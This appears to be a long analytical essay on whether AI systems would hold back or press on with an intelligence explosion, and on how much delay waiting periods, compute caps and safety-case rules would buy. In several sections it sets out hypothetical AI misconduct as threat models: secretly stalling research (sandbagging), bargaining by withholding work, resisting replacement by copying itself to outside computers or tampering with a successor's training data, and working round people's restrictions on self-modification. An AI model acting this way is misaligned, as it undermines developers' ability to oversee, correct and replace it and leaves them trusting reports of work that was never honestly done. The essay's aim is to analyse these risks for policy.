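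### Fear for its goals, concern for people and better terms

An AI system might hold back because it fears for its own goals, because it cares about people, or because it wants something in return for its work. Players have acted out all three motives in role-playing exercises. Each motive can lead to the same refusal, but they would slow research for different lengths of time.

A system that holds back to protect its own goals will stop waiting once it can make a successor share them. If those goals are bad for people, that is the most dangerous moment, because a more capable system with the same goals follows. The delay helps only if people use it to solve alignment before the system does. They would also have to be careful about what they taught the system, because it would have no reason to wait if it learned a technique for aligning AI to any chosen goal.

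A system that cared about people would wait until successors were safe for everyone. It might willingly build a successor with different goals if those goals were better for people. It could decline work on capabilities, put its effort into safety research instead and tell its developers why, though they might not listen. One reader of Manheim's essay fears that the best arguments for a pause would be hard for people to follow, and that company leaders who wanted to continue would have the model trained to stop objecting.

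An AI system that holds back to bargain might ask its developer to preserve its files, spend more on safety or put different people in charge, and go back to full effort when the developer agrees. How much it could get depends on how hard it is to replace. If training the refusal away or switching to another model would take a month, the developer should accept any terms it prefers to a month's delay. In a race where the leader is only a few months ahead, the developer might concede a lot. But it has little reason to agree if it can use a rival's model that will do the same work without conditions.

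Another reader of the essay suggests that a model that expects its developer to replace it might help prevent a misaligned superintelligence, hoping that grateful people would revive it centuries later. Nobody would have promised this, but the reader thinks the model might still trust people to return the favour more than it would trust an unknown superintelligence.

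## The view that AI systems would press on

An AI system that cannot align its successor has a reason to wait, but it may have stronger reasons to go ahead. Some upgrades put its goals at little risk. A rival may overtake it while it waits, or its developer may replace it with a model that does the work willingly. The system may also not care what its successor wants. If these reasons usually outweigh the reason to wait, AI systems will speed up an intelligence explosion, or at least leave its speed for people to decide.

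### Why almost any goal favours more capability

The classic argument is that greater capability helps with almost any goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. Bostrom generalises this in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals because these are useful for nearly any final goal.

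Omohundro's robot is also careful, because a change that subtly altered its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects such a system to study itself in detail and make its goals explicit before it changes anything. Salib's argument starts from the same worry, but Omohundro does not think caution would stop the system for long. If people denied it access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Even a built-in revulsion at changing its code would fail, because the system could build other agents to run the improved version. He calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thinks people should concentrate on making self-improving systems behave well.

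A system with a goal looks for ways around whatever slows it down, so a restraint on an AI system may weaken after people impose it. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a nuclear reactor differs from an AI system in this respect. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite until the chain reaction sustained itself. Each neutron then led to 1.0006 new ones on average, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The pile had no goal, so it did not resist the team's control. In the two-equation model, people can lower u, the share of research capacity in use, and the AI may try to raise it again.

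Today's models are a long way from Omohundro's robot. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems cannot yet remake themselves, because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change, and expect an AI that can improve itself to fix whatever it regards as a flaw.

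An upgrade can be useful to an AI and still not be worth the risk, as in the earlier example of the AI whose only goal is to keep one factory running. AI systems therefore have good reason to press on only if upgrading puts their goals at little risk or if waiting would be worse.

### Upgrades that leave the goal alone

An AI that moves to faster chips keeps the same weights and, presumably, the same goals. Salib replies that getting the chips might take many physical steps, perhaps including building a factory, and that people might notice. Speed could also change priorities. A simulated human brain running very fast would approach problems differently from the person it was copied from, and would find the slow physical world hard to deal with.

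The point about factories is weak when the AI works for a company that is already buying all the chips it can, because the AI then doesn't need to build or hide anything. In Yudkowsky's scenario for a fast takeoff, an AI outside such a company buys or steals time on existing servers, which is much quicker than building a factory.

An AI could also grow without retraining by running more copies of itself. Salib fears that copies would compete, but the AI could run each copy for a single task, shut it down afterwards and forbid it from copying itself. The copies would then have little time to diverge. This does not help if the AI's goal is about itself, because each copy's goal would then be about that copy.

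These upgrades have limits. Better code for running an existing model is about the safest software improvement, since the model's answers need not change. But if the old code used 40% of a chip's peak speed, perfect code would make the model run at most two and a half times as fast. Any further speedup would require more chips or a new model. Safe upgrades may matter more for the extra research they allow on the successor alignment problem, which could end the wait sooner.

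An AI could also change itself in small steps. Suppose it wants to become ten times as effective. For a single jump to be worthwhile, it needs a better than 10% chance of keeping its goal. With ten equal steps, it needs a chance of about 79% at each step, and with a hundred, nearly 98%. Dividing the change into steps therefore gains nothing unless it makes the whole change safer. It may do so, because the AI can stay in charge while it changes and tests a copy, and adopt the change only if the copy passes. Salib's objection to backups, that a system with new goals would refuse to go back, is weaker when the old system makes the decision.

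*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves, however, that no automatic test can be perfect. Such a test is a program that compares an agent with a proposed replacement and always ends by approving or rejecting the replacement. Suppose the agent scores 0, and the replacement runs the test on itself, then scores 0 if approved and 1 if rejected. Approving it lets through a change that is no improvement, and rejecting it blocks a real improvement. A test that uses random numbers also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

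Guarantees are possible again if the tests have a time limit and the number of proposals is fixed, because a computer can then test every proposal. But these guarantees apply only to the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every round while the true score falls. For example, an agent could get better at everything the tests cover and worse at whatever happens after they end.

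The theorem rules out a test that is never wrong and never misses an improvement. A test that rejects everything never approves a bad change, and a slightly less strict one could approve a few changes that are easy to check. A cautious AI can therefore still improve itself, but more slowly than it otherwise could.

Researchers who build coding agents that edit their own code usually continue developing the versions that score best on benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores are a poor guide to how well a version can go on improving itself. Goals are harder to measure than coding skill, so an AI that relied on tests to preserve its goals would have even weaker evidence.

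### What an AI system could prove

An AI would not need to rely on tests if it could prove that its successor would keep the same goal. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to such a proof in a paper on "tiling agents", whose properties repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

Imagine an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, T. If the successor is cleverer, the agent cannot predict its actions and check them one by one. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where they call trust without prediction "Vingean reflection". The agent has to approve the successor's actions in advance, on the grounds that the successor will have proved each of them good. For that it needs to prove,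 using T:

If T proves a statement P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that T can prove this about P only if T can already prove P itself. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption "P is false" to T. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
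4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.
5. The enlarged system therefore contains a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

An agent that trusted T about every statement could thus prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The agent can still approve any action that it has itself proved good, but it does not need a cleverer successor to prove those actions good.

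The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, as Bill Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), even though successors are meant to be more capable. If the first agent begins with ten extra assumptions and gives up one for each successor, none are left after ten generations.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle, one of which is to change the logic. Löb's theorem follows if an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, believes everything its logic proves, and can form sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for this reason, and presents two replacements that avoid the problem.

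Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this by studying agents that choose actions by expected value. It proves that under certain conditions such an agent has no incentive to modify itself. In the paper's most realistic result, a modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also be able to judge how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which the paper compares to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

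Demski and colleagues call these results sketches and say the restrictions on self-modification are severe. The results also concern an agent that is willing to leave itself unmodified, which falls well short of showing that an agent could build something much smarter and still trust it.

None of this has much direct bearing on trained neural networks, because they do not prove that an action is good before they take it. Löb's theorem therefore cannot stop one from building a successor. Even without the theorem, proof would be hard to apply, because nobody can state a network's goals precisely enough to prove anything about them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that any proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's own memory is reliable. An AI can build a successor if it accepts good odds, but it might wait forever if it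 insists on certainty.

### When waiting means falling behind

The earlier example, in which building at once was worth 5 and waiting was worth 8.55, assumed that the AI could still build its successor later. If there is a chance h that a rival company's AI gets ahead during the wait and leaves the first AI with nothing, waiting is worth 8.55 × (1 − h). The AI should then build at once when h is above about 42%.

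Two AI systems with different goals could therefore end up in the same kind of race as two companies. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of aligning a successor if it builds now, and a 95% chance if it waits. The one that finishes first gets 10 if its successor shares its goal, and otherwise neither gets anything. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first, and a system that builds now beats one that waits 90% of the time. (The cost of the delay itself is left out.)

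If both wait, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 = 4.75. A system that builds at once while the other waits can expect 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, so each should wait if it trusts the other to wait. But a small advance in alignment, which people would normally welcome, can start a race. If better methods raise the present chance of success from 50% to 55%, the system that builds first can expect 4.95. Building at once is then the better choice whatever the other system does, so both build and each can expect only 2.75.

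AI systems might avoid this by reading each other's code or predicting each other's choices, as Salib suggests. They may also find it easier than people do to agree on how great the danger is, since their judgement should improve as they become more capable. But training could make agreement harder. A developer that rewards productive research may also reward the belief that current alignment methods are good enough, because a model that holds this belief will probably do more capabilities research than one that doubts it.

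A race might also favour systems with simple goals. An AI that wants paperclips may be able to check that its successor shares its goal sooner than one that cares about everything that matters to people, and would then go ahead first. How much this matters is uncertain, because even a simple goal may be hard to find in a network's parameters. A cautious system could also keep up if it started several months ahead, especially if its lead helped it pull further ahead.

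### Models with little time left

A rival is not the only threat to an AI's position. Its own developer will probably retrain it or replace it within months. Suppose that the chance of this is h, and that the AI's goals then count for nothing. Staying as it is was worth 1, and is now worth only 1 − h. If a successor that the AI builds first would achieve g times as much and share its goal with probability q, building it is the better choice when

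q > (1 − h) / g

The factory AI, for which g was 1.05, needed to be more than 95% sure of success to gamble when its position was safe. If it has a 50% chance of losing its place, a 48% chance of success is enough, and if it has a 90% chance of losing its place, it should accept a chance of success of less than 10%. So even an AI with a very modest goal can have a reason to gamble when it is about to lose everything it wants.

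An AI that objects to being replaced might copy itself to computers its developer does not control and continue its work there. Or it might try to pass its goals on to the next official model by changing the training data or code. To do that, it has to help build the model, and the more useful it is, the more of that work its developer will give it. The AI may therefore help finish its replacement sooner, which is the opposite of what Manheim recommends.

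The prospect of replacement does not always favour speed. An AI that cannot influence the next model's goals but can delay its release gains more time by stalling. Many models may also have no goals that reach beyond their own retirement. The models that gamble first will tend to be those that most overestimate their odds, so people may see failed attempts before a successful one.

People largely determine h, so they can make the gamble less attractive, for example by promising to preserve old models.

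### How developers select for willingness

Developers decide which models to keep, and they are unlikely to keep one that refuses to do research. Suppose a third of a developer's candidate models are willing, a third refuse openly and a third stall in secret. In each generation, the developer removes 90% of the refusers and 10% of the stallers, and the next generation has the same mix as the remaining models. After three generations, 58% are willing, 42% stall in secret and fewer than 0.1% refuse. After ten generations, about a quarter still stall.

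Selection thus removes open reluctance faster than hidden reluctance. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever refusals are easier to detect than poor effort. A developer could therefore see refusals disappear and wrongly conclude that its models were all doing their best.

Training can also reduce some of the hidden reluctance. Most research tasks are small enough that failing one does little harm. A developer can check many of the results and reward the good ones, which discourages consistently poor work. This works best where a computer can score the result, as it can with much of the code that AI systems now write. It helps much less when a model suggests what to study next, because a dull suggestion may be an honest mistake. A model that recognises a training exercise may also work hard there and hold back elsewhere.

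Competition also selects for models that are willing to do the research. If one company's models stall, that company falls behind and a rival's models do more of the work. Reluctance slows the whole field only if it is common among the most capable models, or if the reluctant models can hold up the others. Otherwise, the pace depends mainly on the most willing model near the frontier.

### Models that do not mind what comes next

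The successor alignment problem matters only to an AI that cares what its successor wants. An AI that expects to approve of its successor has no need to hold back from building it, even if the original AI will not survive. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an AI might destroy itself to make way for a more capable one with the same goals. Salib likewise allows that an AI with a perfectly aligned successor might gladly accept being replaced.

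An AI model may expect its successor to have goals it is happy with, even if it hasn't solved alignment. A company usually trains each generation towards similar standards of behaviour, using overlapping methods and data, so two of its models may have more in common than either has with an AI picked at random. If the company's methods produced goals that the current model is happy with, that model has some reason to think similar methods will do so again. The argument is weaker when the company changes its methods, and more capable models may also learn different goals from the same training.

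Some models might not want to keep their present goals. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI with something like human curiosity might decide, on reflection, to replace it with a calculation of how much new information is worth. An AI with conflicting drives could welcome a change that settled the conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes AI more dangerous, because any humane goals that developers had managed to instil might not survive such changes.

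Other models may care only about the task they are given. Developers often reward models for completing tasks, and a model could learn to want exactly that. If asked to make a training program run faster, it would do so without caring about the model that the program later produces. It would not speed up the explosion for reasons of its own either. It would do whatever work people assigned, so the speed would depend on how much they assigned.

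If AI systems without lasting goals can do most of the research, the successor alignment problem may never affect the pace. This possibility may be the most important gap in the case for holding back.

### Which pace each case favours

For an AI that does have lasting goals, much depends on whether it can align its successor and whether it can afford to wait. The answers give four cases:

| Can the AI align its successor? | Will it keep its position if it waits? | Pace it favours | Would people want the same? |
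|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It goes ahead when ready, since a longer wait only postpones the benefits | Perhaps, if its goals suit them, though they may want more time to prepare. No, if its goals do not |
| Yes | No | As fast as possible | Perhaps, if its goals suit them and the likely winner's do not. No, if its own do not |
| No | Yes | Slow, while it works on alignment | Yes, but if its goals are bad for them, they need to solve alignment before it does |
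| No | No | A fast gamble, or an attempt to slow everyone down | Rarely the gamble. They may welcome a slowdown that they control |

A misaligned AI can favour a slower intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and a successor would make four times as many as the AI would but has a 20% chance of sharing its goal. If the AI's position is safe, building the successor is worthwhile only if that chance is above 25%, so the AI waits. People also benefit from the delay.

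An aligned AI can favour speed. Suppose that an AI wants what is best for people and has a 90% chance of building a safe successor now. If it waits a year, that chance rises to 95%, but there is a 30% chance that a careless rival will finish first, and the rival's successor would have only a 50% chance of being safe. Waiting gives about an 82% chance of a good outcome (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5), which is lower than 90%, so the AI should go ahead. People who accepted these numbers would want it to, even without counting the lives that an earlier success might save.

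A model's reluctance or eagerness to press on is therefore only weak evidence of whether it shares people's goals. The pace an AI favours can also change suddenly. If a rival releases a better model, or its developer announces a date for retraining, an AI that had been stalling may decide that waiting has become too risky.

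## How much delay each restraint buys

People who want a slower intelligence explosion can't count on AI systems to hold back, but developers and governments have other ways to slow it. AI research needs labour and chips. Larsen and Dean point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a proposal can slow progress only by reducing one of these inputs or making developers use them less efficiently. A waiting period holds back the best AI researchers, a research compute cap limits the chips, and a delayed training run postpones the next model. A rule that blocks models until there is adequate evidence that they are safe can do any of these.

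Estimates of the delay from each restraint range from a few days to about a year. The estimates for the steps Anthropic had taken by December 2026 are at the low end.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own steps

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators within the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

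He chose this rule because a ban on all AI help would be hard to justify. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently. A waiting period lets these ordinary uses continue while giving people time to examine each new model before using it in the research.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying a pretraining run by at least six weeks. According to Häggström, Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

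### How a waiting period slows the loop

A new model speeds up research only once researchers can use it, so a waiting period lengthens each trip round the feedback loop. In the two-equation model with r = 2 and a first doubling of 6 months, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the ninth takes about 11 days. Suppose that developers finish a new model at every doubling and stop all research until its waiting period is over. These are the lengths of some of the doublings, in days:

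| Doubling | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 183 | 197 | 243 |
| Fifth | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Ninth | 11 | 25 | 71 |
| Thirteenth | 3 | 17 | 63 |

A 14-day wait makes the first doubling 8% longer but makes the ninth more than twice as long. A fixed wait therefore matters most late in the explosion, when progress is fastest. This is an advantage over holding back a fixed share of research capacity, which has to be tightened over time to prevent acceleration.

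The actual delay is shorter than the table shows, because research continues during each wait. Developers can keep using the previous model, which in this example is half as capable as the new one. In 14 days it does as much research as the new model would do in 7, so each wait adds only a week of delay. The ninth doubling then takes about 18 days, and the first nine waits add a total of 9 weeks instead of 18.

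Häggström estimates the delay from Anthropic's promise by adding up the 14-day waits, one for each new generation of Claude. He supposes that after six more generations Anthropic will no longer be able to stop AI, so the waits total 84 days, or less than three months. He considers this estimate generous to Amodei because fewer than six generations may remain and because it assumes no progress during the waits.

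Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than half of Häggström's figure, because the models already in use are only slightly behind the new one. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not delay superintelligence that long.

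Longer waits delay superintelligence more, but with diminishing returns. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delays it by 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1 days. If the return keeps falling, a six-month wait would probably delay it by less than a year.

A waiting period that covers every improvement rules out a singularity, since it keeps Ord's generation time from falling to zero. But capability could still multiply many times over within 14 days.

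Developers could also weaken the rule without openly breaking it. If it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could improve its models in steps too small to count. A startup could use the new model for AI research as a customer, and its discoveries could then reach the developer. A company could also save its hardest problems until the wait ends, then use the new model to make up some of the lost time.

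The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Besides slowing progress, this would postpone the point at which AI systems doing the research could sabotage it or align the next model to themselves. A model that wanted to pass on its goals would have to wait nine months for the opportunity, and people could study it in the meantime.

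### What the takeoff model assumes

The AI Futures Project has used its model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals on two milestones. At the first, an AI system is as good at AI research as the best people, so research is fully automated. At the second, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for these milestones and Gould and Bostock's results for superintelligence:

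| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

A waiting period on new models delays each milestone more than the last. Before full automation, people still do part of the research, and the waiting period doesn't slow them. Afterwards, nearly all the research depends on the models it holds back, and each further generation adds another wait.

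The model is a more detailed version of the feedback loop in the two equations. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) builds on the model and describes two of its main assumptions. The first is that the leading company's computing power grows by about 180% a year, however fast AI progresses. The second is that AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and judging experiments, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

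That second assumption matters a great deal. In ronbodkin's version, AI needs one kind of taste to judge whether a small experiment's result will hold in a large one, and another to judge whether a better score reflects anything valuable. The second kind is harder to train because nobody can measure success quickly. If both kinds improve at the original rate, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If the second improves only one sixth as fast, that milestone moves to February 2029. This 20-month delay is four times the delay from a 90-day wait.

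Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions. He also assumes the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The estimate for a 14-day wait assumes the wait continues throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates. In the doubling example, each wait added a week whether the doubling took 6 months or 11 days. The total delay depended on how many generations were still to come and how much better each was than the last. If this holds in more realistic models, people who expect a slow takeoff and those who expect a fast one could roughly agree that Amodei's waiting period would add months of delay rather than years.

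### Delaying a training run

Anthropic's six-week delay to its pretraining run will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than a 14-day wait would. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model predicts a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The delay is so short because other research continues. During the six weeks, people and AI systems keep looking for better algorithms and data, and the run benefits from whatever they find. They can also use the chips set aside for the run to do experiments. When the run finishes, the new model may be almost as good as the one the company would have had by then without the delay.

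The company can also keep improving the models it already has. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, according to a summary of Anthropic's data in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, so most of the difference must have come from later training.

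Delaying a run would slow progress more if the company also paused reinforcement learning, had to give the idle chips to customers, or delayed every later run. Such a delay is easier to promise than a general slowdown because researchers can keep working, but their continued work also makes the delay less effective.

### Capping research compute

A research compute cap is a broader restraint, because AI agents, experiments and training runs all need chips. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, including safety. Under the cap, the share spent on making AI more capable falls to 19%, while customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. Their cap covers all work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January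 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, helps to show where such a delay comes from. Let L be research labour, human and AI, and C the computing power for research. Then software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

A company that cuts research from 64% to 15% of its computing power reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If its labour stays the same, progress slows by a factor of 1.9. But AI agents run on the same chips. If they did all the work and their numbers fell in proportion, progress would slow by a factor of 4.3. A cap therefore slows progress more as AI replaces human researchers.

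Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's finding that help from AI explains about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. When AI makes researchers more productive, they can make use of more experiments, so a company has good reason to buy them more computing power. Quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, but quadrupling research compute as well makes it four times as fast. After accounting for the extra research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. If that is right, restricting this compute would remove a large part of the speed-up, even with no limit on what AI systems may do.

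A cap on the share of computing power used for research allows more research compute as the total grows. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its computing power also grew fourfold a year, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would return to its old amount of research compute in just over 12 months. It would then stay about a year behind where it would have been without the cut. This delay is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, though the calculation leaves out the feedback from AI progress. A limit on the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would not loosen as the total grew.

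Slowing the growth of computing power, unlike a one-off cut, causes a delay that keeps growing for as long as the slowdown lasts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown steadily because computing power has. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of task length, and a level that AI would have reached in two years takes four. But the model assumes that AI cannot cause an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, which is the danger a research cap is meant to reduce.

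Barnett (2025) doubts that caps on computing power alone would dramatically slow algorithmic innovation. His paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power each took to develop. It also found that the computing power needed for the more demanding innovations had doubled each year, so the same cap would restrict them more over time. A company under a 15% cap could probably still carry out almost any one of these projects, but it could run fewer of them at once.

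The delay also depends on where the extra computing power for safety research comes from. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, taking it from capabilities research delays the end of the takeoff, while taking it from customers leaves every date unchanged. A rule that only sets a minimum for safety might therefore cause no delay, but it could still reduce the danger. In Gan's main case, moving customers' compute to safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested also cuts capabilities research, and it lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point. Delay adds little in that comparison, but Gan limits how far a rule may postpone any capability, so the result does not cover a long slowdown.

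In August, the AI Futures Project proposed restricting research directly by setting minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and for safety research. If those minimums were 70% and 25%, at most 5% would remain for everything else. The company would also have to publish all code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions, so it would have little reason to hide capabilities work in that share. Raising the customers' minimum to 100% would amount to a pause on improving models.

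Limiting the share of chips a company uses for research lets it serve more customers with the rest, and the extra revenue pays for more chips, which offsets some of the delay. Under a percentage cap, only part of the new chips could go to research, but the company would have a larger stock of chips when the cap ended.

Some of the delay from a cap can be lost if progress speeds up after the cap ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. A company could move its chips back to research overnight, but it would still have to do the experiments it had missed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable restraints, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate or a tax that can go up or down. These avoid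 a sudden end to the restriction and suit situations where nobody knows in advance when the most dangerous period will begin.

### Using a cap and a wait together

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), finds caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and recommends both. A cap slows research immediately, because companies already depend on chips. A waiting period is more useful later, because going without the newest model slows research a great deal once AI does nearly all of the work, but less while people still do much of it.

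California may try the combination. In December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research, and it would make them wait before using a new model in that research. They could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and think that, on a quite optimistic view, it might add a year or so of delay.

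Lifland and colleagues worry most that both rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model just below this limit may already be better than a larger one from several months earlier. A company could hold back its large models as the law required but do its research with small new ones. Lifland and colleagues want to remove or revise the exemption. They also worry that companies could have startups do the research for them.

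Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as his median date for full automation of AI research, a month after the bill would take effect. His co-authors expect it later that year. If Kokotajlo is right, the cap would have little time to delay full automation, though the waiting period could still slow what came after.

### Whether to block models until they are shown to be safe

Caps and waits slow both safe and dangerous work. Under the main alternative, a company can use a new model only after making a convincing case that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors reject the case, development stops until the company has dealt with their concerns. The delay could be zero or indefinite, depending on what the auditors accept.

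The AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal policy was a limit on risk, provided governments had enough time to prepare and could run it well. For example, companies might have to keep existential risk below 1% a month. They would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient. A cap on computing power doesn't give them that reason, and it slows them down even when they have strong evidence that the next step is safe.

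Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on safety cases to set the pace yet. The strongest argument is that a developer that waits until danger is close before slowing down may find it harder to slow down than it expected. Even if the developer knew exactly which models were dangerous to use, that would not be enough, because thieves could steal the methods for building a model it had decided not to use. Other companies and countries also have more reason to trust a developer that is already slowing down than one that promises to stop later.

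The quality of the evidence is an even bigger problem. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Companies would then probably continue dangerously with the auditors' approval. Westover grants that auditors might instead block models for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

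As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 in AI research, or a strict limit on research compute, such as zero or 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026. Applying these rules doesn't require agreement about how dangerous a particular model is, but choosing sensible numbers for them still requires a judgement about risk. Westover accepts that governments should assess risk as a whole and set the pace accordingly.

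Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of models to moving compute away from research. A block applies directly to the system that worries people. But if the company is allowed to continue its research with the previous model, a block has the same weakness as a waiting period. To cause much delay, it also has to cover training and other research. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to stop internal training as well as internal use, and Lifland agrees, despite expecting disputes about every decision.

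Fixed restraints are the better way to get a predictable delay while methods for assessing risk are immature. Governments also need the power to block a particular model, because a 15% cap would not stop a company from building and using one it had good reason to think was dangerous.

### How to measure the pace

As a middle course, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This requires a measure of capability. One candidate is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI published this measure in November 2026 for its models since GPT-3.5.

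Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering how they train or test the model, and limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers.

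OpenAI's models show how misleading loss can be. oaoage lists these figures from Anthropic's response:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

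Training compute is also a poor gauge of speed. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the count includes reinforcement learning. A reader replies that the largest models may have used more.

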